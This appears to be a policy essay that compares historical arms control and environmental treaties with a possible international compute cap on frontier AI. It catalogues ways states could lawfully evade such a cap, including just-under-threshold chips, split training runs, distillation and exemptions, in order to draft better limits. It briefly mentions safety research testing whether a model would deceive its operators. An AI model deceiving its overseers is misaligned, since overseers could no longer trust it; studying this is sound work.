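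| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases. Governments agreed limits on early biological, chemical and nuclear technology, but not on early firearms, early rockets or hypersonic vehicles | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites after 1970. The only limit is the Biological Weapons Convention |

A technology can move between these groups, as rockets did. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known open sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and SALT became possible.

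By contrast, talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, yet states accept inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe think this is because the technology has so few uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal reactor secrets, but they expressed no fear for secrets outside the nuclear industry, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

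Vaynman and Volpe explain which limits governments can agree on better than they explain which ones governments keep. They put warships in one of the groups where agreement is easier, and cite the naval treaties as limits that intelligence services could check. An intelligence officer could tell a cruiser from a cargo ship, but telling a 10,000-ton cruiser from a 12,000-ton one was much harder. Countries also raced to build cruisers in full view and within the rules.

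The groups are also small, and Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies themselves. They count the one treaty in the worst group as support for their theory because nobody can verify it. When a technology changed group, they split it at that date, which leaves some room for hindsight, though for rockets they rely on American intelligence estimates from 1962 and 1971 that describe the change. They leave out components such as microprocessors because including them would have favoured their theory, as most components are hard to tell apart and used everywhere.

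Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the worst group for arms control, because its purpose would be hidden in code that no government wants to show. They suggest that states regulate what others do with such technologies, though this would mean responding only after the damage is done. Their forecast does not settle whether states could limit the training of large models, which requires a lot of visible hardware.

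### What the agreement data show about inspection

*Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817. In April 2026, about 60 professionals and students spent two days searching the data for lessons about AI. Their work consists mostly of counts, but it includes agreements that nobody is known to have evaded.

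Strict verification is unusual. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues found that nearly 40 percent of 128 agreements provide for no oversight, not even a right to consultation. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

The number of parties largely determines who inspects. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms and found that in two-party treaties the parties inspected each other in 58 cases out of 61. In treaties with more parties, an international body did the work in 47 percent of cases. Such bodies account for 21 percent of all the mechanisms but for nine of the 13 that deal with challenges to a state's compliance. Satellites and other national means are mostly a two-party affair. All ten clauses that forbid interference with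 them are in two-party treaties, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. The table shows eight of these scores and what later happened to each agreement.

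| Agreement | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START | 58.7 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.8 | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of a violation |
| Iran nuclear agreement | 48.8 | The United States left in 2018 |
| Open Skies (observation flights over each other's territory) | 36.5 | The United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
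| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | In force; the Soviet Union violated it for years |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | In force, with no known weapons or bases |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.8 | In force, with no known violation |

Inspection looks almost harmful in this table because governments ask for inspectors where they most fear cheating. A treaty with weak checks was enough to keep missile bases off the ocean floor because few governments wanted them there. Wan, Miars and colleagues found that treaties on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but they think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The Americans and Soviets had equal reasons to demand access and equal means of doing so. The four agreements at the top of the table ended when a party left or the term ran out, which inspectors cannot prevent.

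*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found no significant link between the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. If anything, signatories were slightly more likely to ratify agreements with more verification. This is some evidence against the common worry that intrusive inspection scares states away from treaties, but it covers only agreements that reached signature. The United States rejected the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention before that stage, partly because of its inspections.

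### Rules on tanker equipment

Oil tankers allow a better comparison than most arms treaties because the same ships came under two kinds of rule. Their operators ignored limits on discharges but complied with a requirement to install separate ballast tanks. After unloading, a tanker used to fill some of its cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and wash others with seawater, then pump the oily mixture overboard. The average tanker lost about 400 tons of oil per voyage this way. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) describes how the MARPOL convention tried to stop it.

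One set of rules limited the discharge. Near coasts, a captain could release only water that left no visible trace of oil. Farther out, the limit was 60 litres of oil per mile, which governments later cut to 30, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database. Over a whole voyage, a ship could discharge no more than one 15,000th of its cargo capacity, or about seven tons for a ship that would otherwise lose 400. The other set of rules dealt with equipment. For example, large tankers built after 1982 needed separate ballast-water tanks and machinery that washed the cargo tanks with crude oil.

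The equipment rules were more expensive to follow than the discharge limits. Separate tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of a voyage, whereas handling the leftover oil carefully could meet the discharge limits and save about $17,000 a voyage. Oil companies generally supported the discharge limits, and most shipping states opposed the equipment rules. Low cost and industry support therefore cannot explain why shipowners obeyed the equipment rules. The saving probably did little to make shipowners obey the discharge limits, because much of it went to the cargo's owner, which was often a different company.

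*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) attributes compliance with the equipment rule to existing inspection systems and prevention, as well as to visibility and punishment. A captain could exceed a discharge limit on any voyage, at night and far from land, whereas an owner would break the equipment rule once, in a shipyard, and the violation would then be visible in every port the ship entered.

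*Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) also contains evidence for a rival explanation. The United States had replaced Britain as the main advocate of tougher rules, and it was more committed and far more powerful. This helps explain why shipping states accepted the equipment rules, but it does less to explain the gap in compliance, since American power backed both sets of rules.

Equipment rules fail when crews can bypass the equipment. In a note from the law firm Winston & Strawn, the American prosecutor Greg Linsin describes an "epidemic" of violations that involve deliberately disabling pollution equipment. Ballast water rules, which are meant to stop ships from carrying foreign organisms, have a different weakness. According to Riviera's *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges*, regulators certify the treatment systems under test conditions, but there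 is little checking of what ships then release. An owner with the right certificate can therefore comply with the letter of the rule even if the ship releases foreign organisms.

Separate ballast tanks also worked because a ship that had them produced little oily ballast. The launchers that SALT I limited were just as easy to inspect, but their number was a poor guide to the number of warheads.

### Banning a whole class of missiles

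The INF Treaty set its limit at zero, so a single missile was enough to prove a violation, which would not be true under a ceiling of 100. A complete ban also leaves no quota to fill and no incentive to put more warheads on each permitted missile.

Even so, the parties had to tell banned missiles from permitted ones. The banned Soviet SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. So for thirteen years, 30 American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left it, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

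Under the treaty, the two governments also gave up less than a ban on a whole class of weapons suggests, because each could easily aim other weapons, including missiles on ships and aircraft, at the same targets. This probably made the ban easier to sign and to keep.

The permanent inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Vaynman and Volpe think the fixed end date made the inspections acceptable, because it limited how much each side could learn about the other's missile industry. The forbidden Russian cruise missile came later, and Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had developed it with the help of an exception for tests. The treaty let a party test a missile intended for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. Russia flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than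 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Although each test looked lawful by itself, together they produced a mobile missile of forbidden range, and deploying it broke the letter of the treaty. Russia said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres.

### A general ban with lists attached

Even a ban on a whole class of missiles has to define the class, and engineers can work around the definition, as Russia did with the range of the RS-26. Like the earlier Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention relies instead on a general-purpose criterion, but it also has inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

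The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which give the OPCW the right to monitor who holds the listed chemicals and who buys their ingredients. A chemical does not have to be listed to be illegal as a weapon. As Chemistry World explains, neither chlorine, used in attacks in Syria, nor Novichok, the Soviet-designed nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, was listed at the time. Using them as weapons still broke the convention.

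Chayes and Chayes complained that a long list in a detailed treaty leads people to treat everything missing from it as allowed. The chemical convention addresses this by using its lists for inspection rather than to define what is banned, so a gap in them weakens inspection but does not make a weapon lawful.

Governments can also change the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists without ratifying the change at home. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) added Novichok agents through this shorter procedure, under Article XV. Russia objected at first but agreed once the others had accepted its proposal to list further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The change took effect on 7 June 2020 (Costanzi Research), 27 months after the attack on Skripal. It was the first change to the lists in the convention's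 history, so the procedure has had little use.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's most solid achievement is the destruction of old weapons. The parties had to destroy their stocks, and either destroy their weapons factories or convert them to peaceful use. They also had to pay for the inspectors who checked the work, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty. By July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tons. The United States finished last, eleven years after the final deadline, a delay that counts as good-faith non-compliance in Búzás's typology.

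Low military value explains part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's success. Soldiers with masks and suits can fight through gas, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. The best-known attacks since then have been on unprotected people, in Syrian towns and at Sergei Skripal's home. Inspections still seem to have mattered, because the Biological Weapons Convention had a similar general ban but no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its official custodians, ran a huge secret programme. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union no longer existed when the chemical convention took effect.

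The main gap in the Chemical Weapons Convention was its exception for law enforcement. Police may use some toxic chemicals, such as tear gas, although no party may use them as a method of warfare. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol based on the opioid fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding some 800 people. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could call this law enforcement, and the parties did not decide until December 2021 that such aerosols are inconsistent with that purpose.

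Secret violation was the more serious failure. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared an arsenal, but secretly kept part of it. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general said that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs from the Assad era, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Any party can demand an inspection of another at short notice, but Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that states do not do so when the suspect has a great power as its patron. Syria's patron was Russia. They would prefer measurements that trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Inspection also needs money, and Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted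 its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### Ozone and the chemicals that replaced CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits substances that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It gives its parties more power to change the rules than the chemical convention does. They can "adjust" the timetable for a listed substance, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and about six months later the new timetable binds all parties, including those that voted against it. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to a full phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996.

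The protocol held partly because the problem was relatively easy. Mitchell (2006) cites research that contrasts the few factories making ozone-depleting substances with the millions of people who could trade illegally in endangered species. He also suggests that governments ban a harmful activity when affordable alternatives exist, and otherwise only slow its growth. Cheap substitutes for CFCs made the protocol easier to obey, but companies developed them partly because they expected limits. DuPont, the largest producer, shelved its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as the negotiations approached.

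The Montreal Protocol has also been violated in secret. After 2012, air samples showed emissions of the banned substance CFC-11 rising by about a quarter, though governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. Independent measurement of the atmosphere had found production that the protocol's own reporting system missed.

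Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, do almost no damage to the ozone layer, but the most common one warms the climate more than 1,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Companies that switched to HFCs were doing what the protocol encouraged, not evading it, and the protocol's fund paid for some of the conversions in poorer countries. As with the move from battleships to cruisers, limiting one harmful thing increased another, but the protocol still achieved its main purpose.

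The power to adjust did not cover HFCs, because it applies only to substances already on the lists. Adding new ones takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016 in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed on an amendment that will cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent over about three decades. Scientists estimate it will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100. It took effect in 2019, and the United States ratified it in 2022, 35 years after governments adopted the limits that helped create the market for HFCs.

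## How a limit on frontier AI could be met without slowing AI

No government has accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI, so none has had the chance to evade one. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, have agreed only to hold talks on it.

### What governments have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due by November, and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The White House did not define an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain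 Unclear* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described their agreement on military AI in an interview (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He worded it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A government could comply with the third version by having one officer approve a plan that software had drawn up and would then carry out. The first version would require people to take part throughout. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,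 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

Trump and Xi remain far apart on AI regulation. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). American AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September. Görgen objects in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026) that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

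The main binding treaty on AI is a convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in September 2024. It commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but does not limit how capable a system may be. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets parties leave out activities that protect national security. The article also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.

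A future agreement might cap the compute used to train AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, among many other measures. Suppose governments adopted only the cap.

### More capability from the same compute

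A compute cap limits one of several things that make AI capable, much as SALT I limited launchers but not the warheads on them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects AI to keep improving even under a cap below the compute that developers now commonly use, because data and algorithms would still get better.

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after four years a developer needs only 1/81 of the compute for the same result. A run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then do what took about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the cap began, which is eight times the EU AI Act's threshold for extra duties.

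Tripling is close to the best-known measurement. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score at predicting text halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The target in the table's last column is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the research group Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025.

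| Compute needed for a given result | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after four years, in FLOP at the old efficiency | Years until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches one of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10.5 |
| Halves every 8 months | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 |
| Falls to a third every year | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 |
| Halves every 5 months | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 |

The cap would still slow AI down. Before any cap, developers were making their largest runs four to five times bigger each year. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year and efficiency triples each year, the effective size of a run grows 13.5-fold a year, or about 33,000-fold in four years, compared with 81-fold under the cap. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, and on that scale the capped developer makes about 42 percent as much progress.

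That percentage is roughly s in the earlier comparison of a government's options, the share of a forbidden capability that it can lawfully recover. Developers barred from bigger training runs would probably put more people to work on algorithms. If that pushed efficiency gains to the fast end of the measured range, s would rise to about 64 percent. With the invented numbers used before, the value of lawful evasion would rise from 3.2 to 5.4, compared with 5 for secret violation. The pace of algorithmic research could therefore determine whether a government prefers lawful evasion to secret violation.

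There is also a reason to expect slower gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement came from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. If other algorithms behave the same way, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would gain less from them than the historical rate suggests. However, existing AI models could help with the research, and a cap on training would not prevent this.

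Data is another way to get more from a capped run. A small model can learn from the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation, and a cap that let existing models stay in service would leave them free to produce those answers. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, assert that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models, although the models' terms forbade it. (The assertion comes from a part of the article that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote.)

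Developers can also move compute into the later stages of training. DeepSeek put the chip time for the final run of its V3 model, in 2024, at about $5.6 million. It then turned V3 into R1, which works through problems step by step, for about $294,000 more. R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model then on sale. A cap that counted only the first stage would have missed the second, which made a large difference at 5 percent of the cost. The EU's AI Act avoids this by adding up the compute for initial training, synthetic data and later fine-tuning.

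Finally, a developer can use the compute after training, when the model answers questions, which a limit on training compute would not restrict. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much compute per puzzle. The developer has to pay for the extra compute again with every answer, so this is a poor substitute for a better model in a service with millions of users. But it suits a government that wants a few very good answers, for example on the design of a weapon.

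### Chips and training runs just under the line

The best evidence of engineers designing AI hardware to stay under a threshold comes from American export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both criteria. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the chips' arithmetic speed for AI, and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote code to compensate for the slower links.

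A year later the department dropped the limit on links and instead restricted chips by arithmetic speed and by arithmetic speed per square millimetre. For less dense chips the speed limit was 2,400, and Nvidia designed one, the H20, that reached 2,368. The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it had more memory and could read it faster, which the rule didn't restrict. Memory matters more for answering users' questions than for training, and the H20 could sometimes beat the H100 at answering them.

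In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a product to get around export limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20, one such redesigned chip, did not require a licence until April 2025, 16 months later. The Trump administration, which had imposed that requirement, relented in the summer and in December agreed to let China buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, though Bessent said there were few orders because the Chinese were building up their own chip industry.

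The H20 looks intentional by Búzás's test, since a chip 1.3 percent under a limit is hard to explain otherwise. It is less clear that the chip defeated the purpose of the rule, because the Commerce Department also wanted Nvidia to keep selling weaker chips to China. The slow response is more worrying for a treaty. The American government could rewrite its rule alone, but it still took a year to respond to the first redesign and longer to respond to the second. The other parties would have to agree to each change under a treaty, and one of them might be the country whose companies were using the gap.

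There is less evidence about training runs. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP does not seem to have deterred anyone, since Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues put two well-known models below it, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. But both could be below it for other reasons, because DeepSeek was short of chips and OpenAI wanted a model that could run on a single chip.

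Developers had little reason to stay under the EU's training-compute threshold. Crossing it brings duties such as testing the model, securing it and reporting serious incidents, which a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training can afford. A cap that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations gives a much stronger reason to stop at 9.9 × 10²³. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer had done so, because developers seldom publish their training compute.

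Governments can also set a threshold so high that it restrains nobody. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a level no known model had reached. This made sense as a way to get early notice, but a cap at that level would have been shallow in the sense Downs and colleagues use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What counts as a run, an export or superintelligence

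If a cap applies to each training run, somebody has to decide where one run ends and the next begins. A developer could train a model up to 10²⁴ FLOP, stop, and later train the finished model for another 10²⁴. Both runs comply with the letter of the cap, although the second model took a total of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Counting the total for each model solves this for a single developer, but not when several companies work on the same model in turn. The European Commission could not treat every company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one. Its guidelines of July 2025 therefore count, as a rule of thumb, only companies that use more than a third of the original's training compute. Two companies that each added 30 percent would together raise the compute behind the model by at least 60 percent, and neither would normally count as its provider. This threshold is sensible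 for a product safety law, but a government could get around a cap that used it by dividing the work among friendly companies.

Export controls had a similar gap, because they covered the sale of chips but not the rental of their computing power. In a review of more than 50 public tender documents, cited by Dodge and Hochberg, Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

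Dodge and Hochberg take such gaps as proof that arms control for AI cannot work. They argue that computing time, trained models and engineering talent are not open to inspections or ceilings, and that the United States should deny China the inputs instead. They have a point about trained models, which are easy to copy. But denying China chips also requires knowing how many there are and where they go. If export controls can track that, the same information would at least help enforce a cap. They also expect China to cheat, but states can use every gap described here without cheating.

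A ban on "superintelligence" would have a worse definition problem than a cap. Scher and colleagues define it as AI substantially smarter than humans "at all cognitive tasks", though their draft relies on compute thresholds and research restrictions rather than on that phrase. In a treaty, the word "all" would create the same kind of loophole as "exclusive" did in the naval definition of an aircraft carrier. A system that could design weapons and break into computer networks better than any person would fall outside the ban if it were no better than people at writing comedy.

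Washington has since made the term "super intelligence" even looser. At the September summit, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese state media did not adopt the term, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence (AI)". If the American usage entered a treaty, "super intelligence" would cover all AI, including spam filters. Two governments could then sign the same text while meaning different things by the term, as the Americans and Soviets did with "heavy" missiles.

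### Research, safety and defence as permitted purposes

Any agreement would probably allow safety research, since the usual argument for a pause is that it gives researchers time to make AI safe. Some of that research needs dangerous models, because a team that wants to know whether a system would deceive its operators, or help someone make a germ weapon, has to test one that might. The US Defense Intelligence Agency used the same reasoning when it planned to make a modified strain of anthrax to test a vaccine.

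An inspector could at least judge a germ laboratory by the quantity of germs it holds, but AI has no equivalent measure. A model trained for safety research is as capable as the same model trained for sale. A developer needs only one copy, and making more costs almost nothing. The closest equivalent would be a limit on how many researchers have access, but adding names to a list is much easier than building a germ factory.

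Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Because of the word "sole", a model with a second purpose loses the exemption, whereas in the gas declaration of 1899 the same word narrowed the ban.

A second, much broader exemption in the same article covers research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Under the Act's preamble, a company's own model may also stay outside the rules if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. The company must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the 10²⁵ condition.

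The EU AI Act's exemption for development before release is reasonable for the EU, because the Act regulates products and an unreleased model harms few customers. A treaty to stop anyone from having a certain capability could not include the same exemption, because the capability comes into being during development. A company or government could then use the model to do AI research, search for software flaws or plan military operations without ever selling it.

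National security exemptions are wider still. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention has its own exclusions. A government can also easily claim a defensive purpose in good faith. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company gave access to a chosen group of defenders so that they could repair the flaws, but anyone with the model could have used it to attack. A government could train such a model above the cap to protect its hospitals and power grid, describe that purpose truthfully, and still gain a powerful means of attack.

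### Data centres, chips and models kept ready

A cap on training would still let a state own the chips needed to exceed it. Companies need enormous numbers of AI chips to run models for their customers, and many of those chips can also train models. A state could therefore obey the cap for years while keeping its breakout time, the time it would need to exceed the cap, very short.

A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the size of the cluster that xAI built in Memphis in 2024, could reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if training achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the whole centre does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, a run a hundred times larger than the cap would take 29 days. By comparison, Iran would have needed about a year under the 2015 nuclear agreement to produce enough weapons-grade uranium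 for one bomb.

Building such a centre from nothing takes longer. According to the figures Finke uses, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre is 12 months. So most of the delay that a cap could impose depends on whether the buildings and chips already exist, and commercial demand ensures that they do. An AI company would not need to design anything specially, unlike Japan's naval planners, who had to design submarine tenders that could become carriers.

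Developers could also prepare for a large run without breaking the cap. They use series of small runs to predict how a large one will turn out, so they could choose the algorithm, collect the data and test the software while staying far below 10²⁴ FLOP. Japan similarly designed its Yamato battleships while the Washington treaty was still in force.

A developer could also keep the models it had trained before the cap took effect, including unreleased ones that might not appear in any declaration. Keeping a model is not training, and the later stages that turn an unfinished model into a useful one might fit under the limit if the count restarted at zero. The countries with the largest models at signature would keep their lead, and would have an incentive to start their biggest training runs during the negotiations.

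None of this would prove bad faith. A company that buys chips to serve its customers and keeps its old models behaves exactly like one preparing to break out. The 2015 agreement with Iran dealt with the same problem by also limiting centrifuges and stockpiles, which meant a much smaller civil programme. A comparable limit on AI chips would restrict services that more than a billion people use.

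## Writing the limits of a frontier AI agreement

Suppose negotiators start with a single clause: "No party shall conduct or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP." A government could obey it and still get much of the forbidden capability through better algorithms, runs just under the line, narrow definitions, permitted purposes, or chips and models kept ready. The most detailed attempt to close these gaps is the 15-article draft agreement, with commentary, that Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025. They describe its numbers as guesses that need more study.

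### Rules and standards

A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, sets out in advance exactly what it forbids. A standard, such as a duty to drive with care, names an aim and leaves someone to judge afterwards whether the driver met it. The 10,000-ton limit on cruisers was a rule, while the ban on holding germs in quantities that have no peaceful justification is a standard.

Rules are easy to check and easy to evade because they set a precise limit. An inspector needs only a measurement to check compliance, and an engineer can use the same measurement to design something that falls just outside the rule. A standard sets no precise limit to design around, but a government accused of violating it can always offer another explanation of what it was doing.

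A compute cap would also stop a company from training a harmless but very large weather model, and allow a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP. A ban on "dangerous AI" would avoid both mistakes if the parties trusted someone to apply it. The United States and China have no judge they both trust, which is a strong reason to begin with a numerical limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI by what it can do, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

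A treaty can also set a numerical limit that triggers a standard when crossed. Under Article II of one draft agreement, the parties assume that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, so the developer has to justify itself, whereas under the Biological Weapons Convention the accuser has to show that a laboratory has no peaceful justification. Below the limits, only Article I's general promise applies, not to permit activities that materially advance toward superintelligence "as described in this Agreement". A government's lawyer would read those last five words as restricting the promise to whatever the other articles list.

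*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and suggests a compute threshold above which development would require rigorous oversight. A developer has less reason to stay just below a threshold that triggers oversight than one that triggers a ban, but the outcome of oversight depends on the overseers' judgement.

### Several limits in place of one

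The first change to the clause is to count all the compute behind a model: "No party shall conduct or permit training that brings the total compute behind any model above 10²⁴ FLOP, including every earlier stage and every developer's share." This stops developers from avoiding the limit by pausing a run and starting another, or by dividing the work among friendly companies. The required records may be impossible to complete, because many developers never published the compute behind models that others now build on.

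Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot stop people from using those models but could stop large changes to them. The main limits in the draft are these:

| Activity | Limit in the draft |
|---|---|
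| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and only techniques on an approved list |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless exempted |
| Further training of a finished model, or any training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
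| Clusters with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only at declared, monitored sites, registered within 120 days |
| New AI chips | Tracked from the factory, with a possible cap on yearly output |
| Research | Restrictions on better general training methods, training spread over scattered sites, and better AI chips |

The limits on training and on chips support each other, much as the limits on centrifuges and uranium did in Iran. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴, so cheating with a small undeclared cluster would be slow.

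The cluster limit counts memory as well as speed, which matters for chips such as Nvidia's H20 that are slow but have plenty of memory. The institute's alternative version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, counts only speed, so a government could keep 107 H20s together without declaring them. Counting memory cuts the number to 13.

The definitions still do not make clear whether the compute from successive runs on the same model is added together, although the commentary refers to total training compute. Read literally, the draft would let a developer put an old model through a hundred further runs of just under 10²² FLOP each. None would have to be reported, and together they would come to nearly ten times the limit on further training. Inspectors at a declared site might notice, but the developer could argue that the text allows it. One more sentence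 in the definitions would fix this.

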